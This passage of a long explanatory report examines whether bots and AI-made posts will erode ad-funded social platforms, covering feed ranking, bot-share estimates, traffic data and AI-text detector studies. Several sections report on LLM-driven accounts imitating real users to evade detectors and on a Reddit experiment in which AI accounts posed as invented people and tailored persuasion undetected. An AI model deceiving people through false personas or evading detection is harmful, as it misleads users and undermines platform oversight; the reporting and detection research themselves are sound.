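# Will AI-Generated Content and Automated Accounts Change How Social Platforms Are Built and Paid For?

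## The claim, its four steps and the terms it uses

Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X let people post to one another for free and earn most of their money by showing advertisements among the posts. Some commentators predict that AI will undo this arrangement. Software can cheaply write posts, make pictures and run accounts, so machines may eventually produce most of what appears on the platforms. On this view, people will lose interest, advertisers will pay less to reach them, and companies that keep their users inside closed systems will have to open up, check that their users are human, or lose them to open networks that no single company owns.

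The marketing blog post *Will AI Bots Kill Social Media?* (2025) gives the short version: bots end up talking to bots, real people leave for Discord and group chats, and the owners' income dries up. A longer one is by O’Sullivan, in *The Last Days Of Social Media*, an essay that expects users to drift into "a billion little gardens" of private and federated spaces. Alexis Ohanian, who cofounded Reddit, expects a next generation of social media that is "verifiably human", according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*. These writers differ in emphasis, but together they describe a chain of four steps:

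1. Automated accounts or AI-made posts come to dominate engagement, meaning the likes, comments, shares and viewing time that a platform records.
2. People spend less time on the platform, or leave it.
3. Advertisers pay less.
4. Closing the platform off stops paying, so its owner opens it up, verifies its users, or loses them to open networks.

Only step 1 is a plain question of fact. Someone with enough access to a platform could count its bots and AI-made posts today, though this may be hard in practice. The other steps predict how users, advertisers and owners will behave, and each makes a claim about cause. Researchers can measure time spent and advertising revenue, but a fall in either supports the claim only if bots or AI-made posts caused it. People also leave a platform because a rival is more fun, and an owner may put up a login wall, a rule that visitors must sign in to see most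 of the site, to keep AI companies from copying its posts.

The whole sequence is also less likely than any one of its steps. Suppose each step had a 70% chance of happening once the steps before it had happened. The chance of all four happening would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. But the final outcome could come about in other ways. For example, a platform whose advertising income hasn't fallen might start verifying its users because a law on children's accounts requires it.

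The step most open to dispute is the one from saturation to departure. O'Sullivan reports that interaction is falling, with engagement on Instagram down 24% in a year, but concedes that time spent on the platforms remains high because people do not know how to stop scrolling. This matters because a platform can show advertisements to someone who scrolls and never presses "like". The newsletter writer Broderick (2026), in *An AI-generated internet is boring actually*, argues that humans do not have to care about an internet that AI generates, which leaves open whether people who stop caring will leave or stay. In 2023 Robert Mariani imagined them staying, in a scenario for The New Atlantis set in 2026. Bots overrun the open sites, but some people are comfortable there because bot posts are sometimes the best on offer, and their presence keeps the revenue coming. If Mariani is right about readers,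 the argument fails right after its first step.

### How a feed platform works

A feed is the running list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. There are always far more candidate posts than anyone could read, so the platform ranks them, mainly by how strongly it expects this user to react to each one. Twitter, now X, published its formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that no major platform had done so before. For each pairing of a user and a post, machine-learned models estimate the probability of each possible reaction. The system multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

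score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. A more argumentative post, with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, would score 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 and rank higher in the feed, even though users are less likely to like it. The Knight First Amendment Institute cautions that doubling a post's score may multiply its reach by more or less than two, because users' reactions feed back into the system.

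PPC Land (2026) reported that X released the code of a newer version in January 2026. According to documentation from X, the feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and from the whole network, and a model built on the Grok AI system predicts the reactions to each post. Each post's final score is still a weighted combination of those predictions. Advertisements are another source of candidates for the same feed.

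Unless the owner adds a separate rule, a sum like this favors whatever draws reactions, whether a person or a program wrote it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the recommendation system treats users' likes and shares of AI-made posts as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice president of product, has said that Facebook treats AI-made content the same as content that humans make. Bots can also press "like", so software can both write posts and supply the reactions that the system counts as users' interest.

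Access is free because the platform sells its visitors' attention. Advertisers pay for impressions (single showings of an advertisement) or for the clicks and purchases that follow. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, points out that this business rests on the assumption that visitors are human. It also depends on enclosure. In a walled garden, the owner controls accounts, data, access and advertising, and users cannot take their contacts with them when they leave. People stay where their friends are, and only the owner can sell access to them. A federated network, such as Mastodon, works more like email, with many independent operators running their own services and exchanging posts through a shared protocol. Step 4 is a claim about which of these two designs will make money.

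### Bots, borrowed words, false personas and agents

Arguments about "bots" often run together four things that would affect a platform quite differently.

An automated account, or bot, is one whose posts, replies or clicks come from software without a person acting each time. California's statutory definition (2024) is similar and covers online accounts where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. A bot does not have to pretend to be anyone, and Meta's own AI accounts are openly bots. Li and Banks quote Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president of product for generative AI, who expected these accounts to exist on its platforms in the same way that human accounts do.

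People also post text that AI wrote. AI-made content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model generated or largely rewrote, whoever posted it. For example, the technology company Pangram found signs of AI in 41% of long posts on LinkedIn, where people appear under their own names and job titles, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*. The figure doesn't measure how many of the accounts are automated.

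Legislators, like commentators, can blur the line between AI-generated content and automated accounts. *CA AB410*, a California bill from the 2025–2026 session, would widen the state's definition of a bot to include accounts whose posts are substantially all the output of generative AI, if a reasonable person could take the account for a human. An account run by a person who pastes in every post from a chatbot could then count as a bot.

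An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it, and the operator may well be a person. O'Sullivan's example is the flirtatious woman in the replies who turns out to be a man in a compound in Myanmar. Mariani recalls that Reddit's founders filled the young site with sockpuppets, accounts in which they posed as many different users, to make it look busy and to set its tone. A real account can also mislead. Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory* alleges that users' posts were widely falsified on a science forum founded in 2001, so that a member's name above a post did not show who had written it.

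An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that browses or acts online, often on a person's behalf. It may click links and fill in forms without ever posting or holding a social media account. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN, which measured a 7,851% rise in one year in traffic from agents that take such actions. Agents are awkward for advertisers because nobody looks at the ads they load, but the person using the agent may still buy something.

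A remedy for one of these can be useless against another. A personhood check, which is any test that an account belongs to a human being, could shut out the disguised bot. But the man in the compound would pass it because he is human, and it would not remove LinkedIn's AI-written posts. Stronger checks, which also limit each human to one account or a few, would have hindered Reddit's founders. Neither kind of check would affect the agent that reads public pages without signing in.

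### Saturation by accounts, posts or attention

Saturation means that most of what a platform carries comes from automated accounts or is AI-made. "Most" can refer to accounts, posts or attention, and these shares can differ greatly.

If a platform has 1,000 accounts, 50 of them bots, and each bot posts 40 times a day while each person posts once, the bots are 5% of accounts but write 2,000 of the day's 2,950 posts, or 68%. If the ranking system places bot posts lower, so that each gets 2 views while each human post gets 50, bot posts receive 4,000 of the 51,500 total views, or about 8%. Any of these three figures could be reported as the platform's bot share.

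On real services, AI-made content's share of uploads can differ from its share of attention. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative economy, cites a figure from the music streaming service Deezer that AI-made tracks made up 44% of new uploads in April 2026. Yet these tracks draw only a small share of Deezer's streams. The reverse is also possible. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI-made cat video that has drawn 186.5 million views. It counts as only one post, so a few dozen hits like that could give AI-made content a large share of attention on a platform where it is a small share of uploads.

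The automated share of web traffic is yet another quantity. Osmonbekov reports an estimate by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. Those requests include ones from crawlers that gather text to train AI models, which fetch pages without posting anything or appearing in anyone's feed.

The share of attention that machine-made posts receive matters most for the four-step claim, because users can tire only of what they see. If a ranking system buries a million of these posts, they give users little reason to leave. The number of posts still matters to the company that has to store, sort and police them, and the number of accounts matters to investors and advertisers who want to know how many real people use the platform.

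### The dead internet theory

The factual half of the claim predates the chatbots. Versions of a "dead internet theory" circulated on 4chan and similar forums from the late 2010s, according to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*. The theory took its lasting form in 2021, in a long post by a user called IlluminatiPirate on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. The post said the internet had died around 2016 or early 2017 and was now "empty and devoid of people". Its explanation was a conspiracy in which the U.S. government used AI to deceive the whole world's population and corporations joined in to sell things. Most readers met the idea through Kaitlyn Tiffany's article that year, The Atlantic's *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*. Tiffany described a run of Twitter accounts that posted near-identical lines beginning "i hate texting", one of which drew more than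 48,000 likes. Some users offered these accounts as evidence for the theory. Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) described the commercial part as close to the truth but said it required no secret plot, since companies openly use data to pursue sales.

Language models revived the observation but not the claim of a plot. The texting accounts had looked suspicious because they repeated themselves, whereas a language model can phrase the same thing a thousand ways. ChatGPT made this ability available to the public in late 2022. In 2023, Mariani called the theory fun but untrue, "at least not yet", and argued that a bot need not be intelligent to pass for a person, only good enough to fool people who are not on their guard. A bot that can fool people can also fool spam filters. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that there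 seemed to be "a lot of LLM-run Twitter accounts now" (LLM stands for large language model). The computer scientist Hal Berghel made the academic case for the theory in the January 2026 issue of *IEEE Computer*. According to a notice from UNLV, his university in Las Vegas, the core of the theory, without the conspiracy claims, predicted what generative AI has since done for disinformation networks such as Pravda, which spreads synthetic fake news and also tries to plant its material in the models themselves.

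## How many accounts and visits are automated

No platform with billions of accounts can examine each one by hand, so every published bot share is an estimate. Companies usually have reviewers check a random sample. The reviewers look at each account's profile, posts, active hours and connection details to decide whether it is fake, and the company applies the share of fakes to the whole platform. Outside researchers usually train a classifier instead, using accounts that people have already labeled as bots or humans. The program learns which traits separate the two, such as the high posting rates, regular posting hours, odd following patterns and overused hashtags of older bots. It then scores a much larger set of accounts, and any account above a chosen cutoff counts as a bot.

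Unreliable labels are a bigger problem than chance error in the sample. If 5% of accounts are fake, a random sample of 9,000 will usually give a figure between 4.5% and 5.5%. But reviewers can rarely be certain who runs an account, and a change in how they work can move the result when nothing on the platform has changed. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

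### What an imperfect detector does to the count

Suppose 500 of a platform's 10,000 accounts (5%) are bots, and a detector catches 90% of bots and correctly clears 95% of humans. It would flag 450 bots and 475 humans. Those 925 accounts are 9.25% of the platform, nearly twice the true share of bots, and only 49% of them are bots. Because humans outnumber bots nineteen to one, a 5% error rate on humans produces about as many flags as a 90% success rate on bots.

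Someone who knows the detector's error rates can work back to the true share. Call that share p. The detector flags 90% of the bots and 5% of everyone else:

flagged share = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)

With 9.25% flagged, p = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 0.05, which is the correct 5%.

The correction estimates the number of bots but doesn't identify which of the 925 accounts are bots, so it can't help a company decide whom to ban. The estimate also depends heavily on how often the detector mistakes a human for a bot. For the same flags, assuming a rate of 3% gives a bot share of 7.2%, while assuming 7% gives 2.7%.

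### Twitter's 5% and the fight over it

From 2013, when it went public, Twitter told investors that fewer than 5% of its active users were false or spam accounts. In 2017 Onur Varol, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They trained a classifier on more than a thousand features of each account, covering its behavior, contacts and language.

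Both estimates could be roughly right, because they cover different populations and define the problem differently. In its later filings, Twitter counted people who logged in on a given day and could see ads, many of whom never post. Varol and colleagues studied English-language accounts that posted regularly, which probably include more bots. They also looked for any kind of automation, including harmless accounts that post headlines or weather reports, whereas Twitter looked for deception and spam.

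In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In May he announced that the deal was on hold until the company could support its estimate that fake or spam accounts made up less than 5% of users, and he suggested the true share might be 20% or more. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, replied that reviewers checked thousands of randomly chosen accounts every quarter, and that outsiders could not reproduce the estimate because reviewers used private information such as IP addresses and phone numbers. Musk tried to withdraw in July, and Twitter sued.

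In court filings, Musk's side relied on Botometer, a public detector from the same research group as the 2017 study, and alleged that a third of visible accounts were false or spam. Twitter answered that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as probably a bot. Kaicheng Yang, who maintained the tool, told the BBC that such a percentage depends on the cutoff score the user chooses. Musk completed the purchase at the original price that October, before any trial, so no court ruled on the number.

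### Meta's estimate

The best recent series of estimates covers Facebook. In a report under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 3% of Facebook's monthly users in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second. The next report, Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), puts them at about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Because Meta switched from monthly to daily users halfway through the year, the first two figures are not directly comparable with the last two.

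Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, also estimates that less than 5% of the daily users it counted across all its apps in the fourth quarter of 2025 had only "violating" accounts. Meta defines these as accounts it believes someone intends to use in ways that break its terms, including bots and spam accounts. The estimate was higher than the previous one, but Meta believes the increase came from a change of method.

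The 5% figure may differ from the share of accounts that are bots. It covers violating accounts, which include those of people who send spam by hand but presumably not the AI accounts that Meta runs openly. It also leaves out anyone Meta believes has one legitimate active account, however many violating accounts they also have, so a spammer with ten bots and one ordinary profile may add nothing to the figure. Encryption limits what reviewers can see on WhatsApp. Meta warns that the true number may differ significantly from its estimate.

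Outsiders can't check the sample behind Meta's 5% figure, and Meta has a reason to prefer a low number because advertisers pay it to reach people. But misleading investors carries legal risk, and Meta's reviewers have device and network data that academics can't see. The figure is probably a fair estimate of the fakes those reviewers can recognize, but it doesn't include the ones they miss.

### Why removals say little about prevalence

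Platforms publish removals more readily than shares, and the totals are enormous. Facebook's figures show how loosely the two are connected.

| Quarter | Fake accounts Facebook removed | Meta's estimate of the fake share |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2019 | 2.19 billion | 5% of monthly users |
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
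| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Between the first and second quarters of 2025, removals fell by almost a third while the estimated share of fake accounts rose. In 2019, removals nearly equaled the number of users. *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year* (Segarra, 2019) compares that total with the 2.38 billion people then using Facebook each month. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained that attackers were using software to create large volumes of accounts at once, according to *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months* (Youn, 2019). Facebook said that it caught most of these within minutes of registration, before they could count as active users. An attacker who retries a blocked sign-up a million times can therefore add a million removals even if no user encounters any of the accounts.

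Removals can rise because attackers try harder, because the company looks harder, or because it lowers its threshold for banning accounts. The VAB, a trade group for television companies that compete with Meta for advertising, added up Facebook's 2025 bans and got 3.5 billion. The group treats this total as a proxy for the scale of fraud, but a high count can also indicate aggressive enforcement, as PPC Land notes in *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*.

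In written evidence to the UK Parliament, Meta reported that it had removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter, and that its automated systems had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage leaves out fake accounts that nobody noticed, so the company could catch a tenth of all fakes and still report 99.9%.

The recent public figures for X mostly count removals. Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced in October 2025 that the company had purged 1.7 million reply-spam bots in a week. In April 2026, during a wave of bans, Bier wrote that X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 accounts in a day. The pace was much higher in 2018, before ChatGPT was available to run reply bots. *Twitter’s Huge Purge of Fake Accounts* (Morris, 2018) reported 70 million suspensions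 in May and June of that year, or more than 1.1 million a day. The lower recent rate of suspensions is not good evidence that bots have become rarer.

In July 2026 Bier announced the removal of 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate their replies. At April's pace, X would remove that many in under four hours. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports that most of the accounts were posting commentary about AI to build a following, hoping AI companies would pay them for promotion. One spammer outside this group had changed method 40 times in six months as X blocked each approach. X also removed at least one person who said they were a real user, and reinstated them about 12 hours after they asked for a review. A removal total therefore includes some humans, as the 925 flagged accounts did, and leaves out bots whose latest methods still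 work.

### Bots as a share of web traffic

Much larger percentages come from companies that monitor web traffic. On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) reprinted the post and put the bot share at 57.2%. Prince had expected this in 2027 and attributed it to the rapid growth of AI agents.

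Press accounts differ on the details. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, dated the crossover to April and described the measure as "search requests", with bots at 61.9% by late August. By Cloudflare's own definition, which Affiverse quotes, the company counts requests for HTML, the file that contains a web page's text and structure. That is narrower than "traffic" and has nothing to do with search. Cloudflare sometimes uses the broader term itself. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on the company's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote that more than half of all internet traffic was now non-human.

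Humans still make well over half of requests when every kind is counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's public data and found that bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. When a person opens a page, the browser also fetches its images, scripts and fonts, often dozens of files, whereas many crawlers take only the page. Counting every file raises the human share, which probably explains part of the difference from counts of pages alone.

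Cloudflare's earlier data also cast doubt on "first time". *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) sorted HTML requests into humans, AI bots, Google's crawler and other bots. At the start of 2025, the "other bots" group alone made half of the requests, seven percentage points more than humans did. Humans therefore made about 43% and bots of all kinds about 57%, almost exactly the split that Prince announced 17 months later. The human share rose to 47% by December 2, 2025, which was more than any single group of bots but still less than half. Unless Cloudflare changed how it sorts requests in the meantime, bots were already ahead for much of 2025.

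Cloudflare's detector gives each request a score. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* defines scores of 1 to 29 as likely automated and 30 or above as likely human. TechnologyChecker noticed that the bot share of all requests jumped by about two points on September 24, 2026, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. People and bots in three unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behavior overnight, so TechnologyChecker suspects that the classification changed. The rise over the whole year is larger than this jump and began well before it, so automated traffic has very probably grown.

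For social platforms, though, what the bots are doing matters more, and mostly they are reading. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were collecting material to train AI models. TechnologyChecker found that shopping sites received the largest share of requests from verified crawlers, about a quarter. Agents also add to the total, because one person's question can trigger many automated requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen, an AI research engineer at the company, gave the example of someone who asks a research agent one question and the agent runs about 20 searches to answer it.

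The ratio barely reflects most human use of social media, because scrolling in a phone app doesn't request a new web page and Meta delivers its feeds over its own network, not Cloudflare's. The shares by country also show that the ratio doesn't count people. Hello Partner lists Gibraltar at 92.8% bots and Singapore at 76.3%. TechnologyChecker attributes the highest shares to data center hubs, where the machines sending the requests are located.

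Bots overwhelmed at least one social site in 2026. Digg, a link-sharing site that Alexis Ohanian helped relaunch, shut down its app in March and laid off staff. In a company post that Rogelberg quotes, Digg said that spammers had arrived within hours of the launch because Google's search engine still gave weight to links from the site. The spammers wanted Google to find their links and had little need for Digg users to read them. A small site with a trusted old name and few real users is unusually vulnerable to this kind of spam. Digg's experience is therefore weak evidence about Facebook or TikTok, where a handful of bots would be a tiny share of billions of users.

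### Why the account estimates may be too low

Every method described so far can find only the bots that a reviewer or a program can recognize, and language models have made bots harder to recognize. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harder, using 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each user, a model read some of the person's past messages and wrote a short profile. A second model used the profile, sometimes with examples of similar conversations, to write a message in that person's place in a discussion. This produced pairs of messages, one human and one AI-generated, at the same point in the same thread.

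The researchers also tested detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of posts from actual AI-driven accounts on Twitter. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On single posts, five existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Detectors the researchers trained on their own imitations reached only about 0.72.

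The detectors did much better when they judged whole accounts. The best of the new detectors scored 0.99 averaged over an account's posts, and about 20 posts per account were enough for 0.97. A platform that can see an account's history therefore has a decent chance of catching a bot, while a user who sees one reply has almost none. But the test was easy, because the Fox8-23 bots had exposed themselves through posts that revealed an AI was writing, and they date from before the current generation of models. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect detectors to do worse against today's bots, and found that larger models and models with more context about the person they imitated were harder to detect.

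Better bots can distort an estimate without anyone noticing. Suppose bots double to 10% of accounts, and their new fluency halves the catch rate of the detector described earlier, from 90% to 45%. The detector now flags 4.5% of accounts correctly and another 4.5% by mistake, or 9% in all. An analyst who still applies the old correction gets (0.09 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 4.7%, which is slightly lower than the estimate published before the number of bots doubled.

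Independent researchers used to check the companies' figures, but they have lost much of the data they worked with. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023, after Musk took over, and Botometer could no longer score new activity. Reddit began charging for large-scale access the same year, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that let outsiders follow popular public posts, in 2024. The effects are visible in the work of Trokhymovych and colleagues, whose Reddit messages stop in October 2018 and who exported their Telegram chats by hand. Outsiders can no longer easily get the posting times and networks of contacts that earlier detectors used, and text alone is a poor substitute.

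An experiment on Reddit suggests that ordinary users rarely notice AI-written accounts. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts on r/changemyview, a forum with millions of members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to infer the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts. In a draft paper, they reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that users never raised the concern that AI might have written them.

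Detection did not fail completely. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had caught many of the accounts, so its own systems detected more than its users did. Still, the forum's volunteer moderators, who enforce a rule against undisclosed AI, learned of the experiment only in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. The researchers said they had checked each comment before it was posted, which makes these closer to inauthentic accounts posting AI-made text than to bots running alone. About 1,700 comments over four months are too few to show what share of Reddit is automated.

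## How much posted content is made by AI, and how much attention it gets

Bot counts miss people who paste a chatbot's text into their own accounts, which is a large source of AI-made content. To measure that content, researchers have to judge the posts rather than the accounts. The detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues tried on single chat messages did little better than guessing. Longer texts give detectors more evidence, so most surveys of AI writing leave out short posts.

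### Web pages

AI writing is easiest to measure on the open web, because anyone can download its pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organization, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of the English-language pages they sampled from July 2026. Their study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month. A free model from Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI authorship.

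Many pages in that snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. That figure is based on far less data, because only 10% to 15% of pages, or at most about 1,500 of the 10,000, have a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web. However, Dolezal and colleagues also found a 35% share among newly published websites, using a different archive.

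The detector's errors have little effect on the overall estimate. It flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, so perhaps one point of the 10% is error. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's paid model, which agreed with the detector on 96% of them. High agreement is expected when most pages are labeled human. Two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to estimate the share of AI pages, but not to accuse a particular page's writer of using AI.

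The results provide little direct evidence about social platforms. Common Crawl collects only pages that anyone can open, so it includes few sites that require a login. AI text was also much more common on some of the sites it does cover than on others, at about 9% of .com pages in early 2026 and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The sample isn't weighted by readership, so a page nobody has opened counts as much as a newspaper's front page.

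### Posts on the screens of people who use a detector

Two companies have measured posts that at least one person saw. Both offer browser extensions that scan social media posts as the user scrolls and flag the ones that look AI-written.

*AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), written by Pangram's chief executive, covers 1,002,627 posts collected through the company's extension from users who agreed to share their results after its launch in April 2026. Pangram excluded posts under 50 words and counted each post once. It classified 13.8% of all posts as AI-generated, and 25.7% of posts over 250 words. LinkedIn accounted for a third of all posts and 62% of the AI-generated ones.

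On Reddit, 4.4% of items were AI-written, but the share was 11.6% among posts that start a discussion. The overall share is lower because 72% of items were replies, and people wrote 98.1% of those. When Pangram held length constant, an opening post was still about five times as likely to be AI-written as a reply. More people probably read the opening posts than the replies.

GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, published a larger count in December. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's extension scanned 43 million distinct posts on nine services between February 23 and October 31, 2026. From July to October, it flagged 18% of posts on five social platforms as AI and another 3% as mixed.

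| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

The Pangram columns show the share of posts from April to June that were fully AI-generated. The Decoder took these figures from Pangram's chart for *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. A dash means the figures do not cover that platform. Pangram did not scan Facebook or YouTube, and GPTZero's 18% leaves out Medium and Substack. The YouTube figure probably covers written posts, not videos.

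Both companies found a much higher share of AI-written posts on LinkedIn, where people use their real names, than on Reddit, where most are anonymous. They also found that longer posts are more likely to be AI-written on most platforms. GPTZero flagged 38% of posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters.

It is harder to say how far the numbers apply to people who don't use the detector. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Spero says they are probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector dislike AI posts and are more likely to block the people who write them. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text, which would push the figures up. The data also leaves out scrolling in phone apps, because the extension runs in a desktop browser.

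404 Media treats Pangram's data as a measure of what people see, and it is closer to that than Pew's. But Pangram counts each post once, so a post that reached a million people weighs the same as one that reached three. People also don't read every post that appears on their screens. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg in a story reprinted by the Deccan Chronicle that the detector saves time "because I definitely won't even open and read those posts".

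### How far to trust the companies that sell detectors

Pangram and GPTZero sell AI detectors, so they benefit when AI text looks common, but they also need customers to believe that they rarely flag human writing as AI. Pangram reports a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which PPC Land notes is the company's own figure. If it is right, false positives add almost nothing to the measured share of AI text, and any AI text the detector misses would make the true share higher. Pew has no product to sell, but it used Pangram's model, so a flaw in the way Pangram builds its detectors could affect both sets of results.

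A third seller, Originality.ai, classified 81.2% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as likely AI, according to AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026), while GPTZero's figure for the same month was 42%. Originality.ai included only posts of at least 100 words on nine topics. Longer posts are more often AI-written, but Pangram found only 41% even among those over 250 words. Sampling may explain some of the difference. An earlier Originality.ai study, which put the share at 53.7%, sampled only 99 influential profiles. The rest probably comes from how the detectors treat human drafts polished by AI, which one company may call AI and another human or mixed. "About 40%" is therefore a fair summary of two detectors' results, but the true share depends partly on how much AI editing it takes for a person's post to count as AI-written.

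The rise in the share of AI-generated posts is more certain than the share itself, because a detector with a steady bias can still register a change. The share of LinkedIn posts that GPTZero flagged as AI-generated rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, on a sample of more than 10 million posts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the share across platforms rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% by July, and has since stayed between 18% and 19%. The earlier figure covers only LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the later ones add Facebook and YouTube. This change probably did not create the rise, since the unweighted average of the later rates for LinkedIn, X and Reddit alone is 20%.

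### Video and images on TikTok and Instagram

Text detectors are no help on platforms where people mostly look at images and videos. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues checked TikTok and Instagram by eye. The study was done for AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms and wants stricter labeling of AI content. In June 2025 the researchers opened new accounts as users in Spain, Germany and Poland, searched for 13 hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history, and examined the top 30 results for each search. Two people judged each item separately, without seeing its caption or any AI label. After a trial round they disagreed on about 4% of items and settled those by discussion.

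On TikTok, they found AI imagery in 183 of 720 results on June 16 (25%) and in 161 of 690 ten days later (23%). Instagram had far less. The report gives 4.9% in its text and 2% to 3% in its breakdown by country, a difference of only a handful of posts. More than 80% of TikTok's AI items came from accounts that specialize in mass-producing AI content with automated tools. About half of TikTok's AI items were labeled as AI.

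Stanusch and colleagues studied search results because they are easier to compare across people than feeds, which adapt to each user. But search isn't how most people use TikTok. The researchers also picked some hashtags because AI images of Donald Trump and the pope had already gone viral, which probably raised the figure. They included repeats, which were 31% of TikTok results, so one popular AI video could be counted several times. The data is a year and a half old, and video generators have improved a great deal since. A newer study cited by PPC Land found that 21% of the videos YouTube Shorts showed to new users were AI-made.

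Both video figures are well below half. They cover what a ranking system showed people, so they are better evidence about attention than a count of uploads.

### Whether AI-written posts draw more reactions

People can share a platform with AI posts without responding to them. The best evidence on whether people respond comes from Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*. They used a commercial database to collect public LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and kept the 995,629 posts of at least 50 words, which came from 420,288 authors.

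They scored the posts with the same open Pangram model that Pew used. The model gives each post a probability of belonging to each of four classes, numbered from 0 for human-written to 3 for AI-generated, with edited text in between. The score is the average class, weighted by those probabilities and divided by 3:

AI score = (1 × P(class 1) + 2 × P(class 2) + 3 × P(class 3)) ÷ 3

The model scores each post from 0 (certainly human) to 1 (certainly AI). A score of 0.5 can mean that AI edited the post or that the classification is uncertain.

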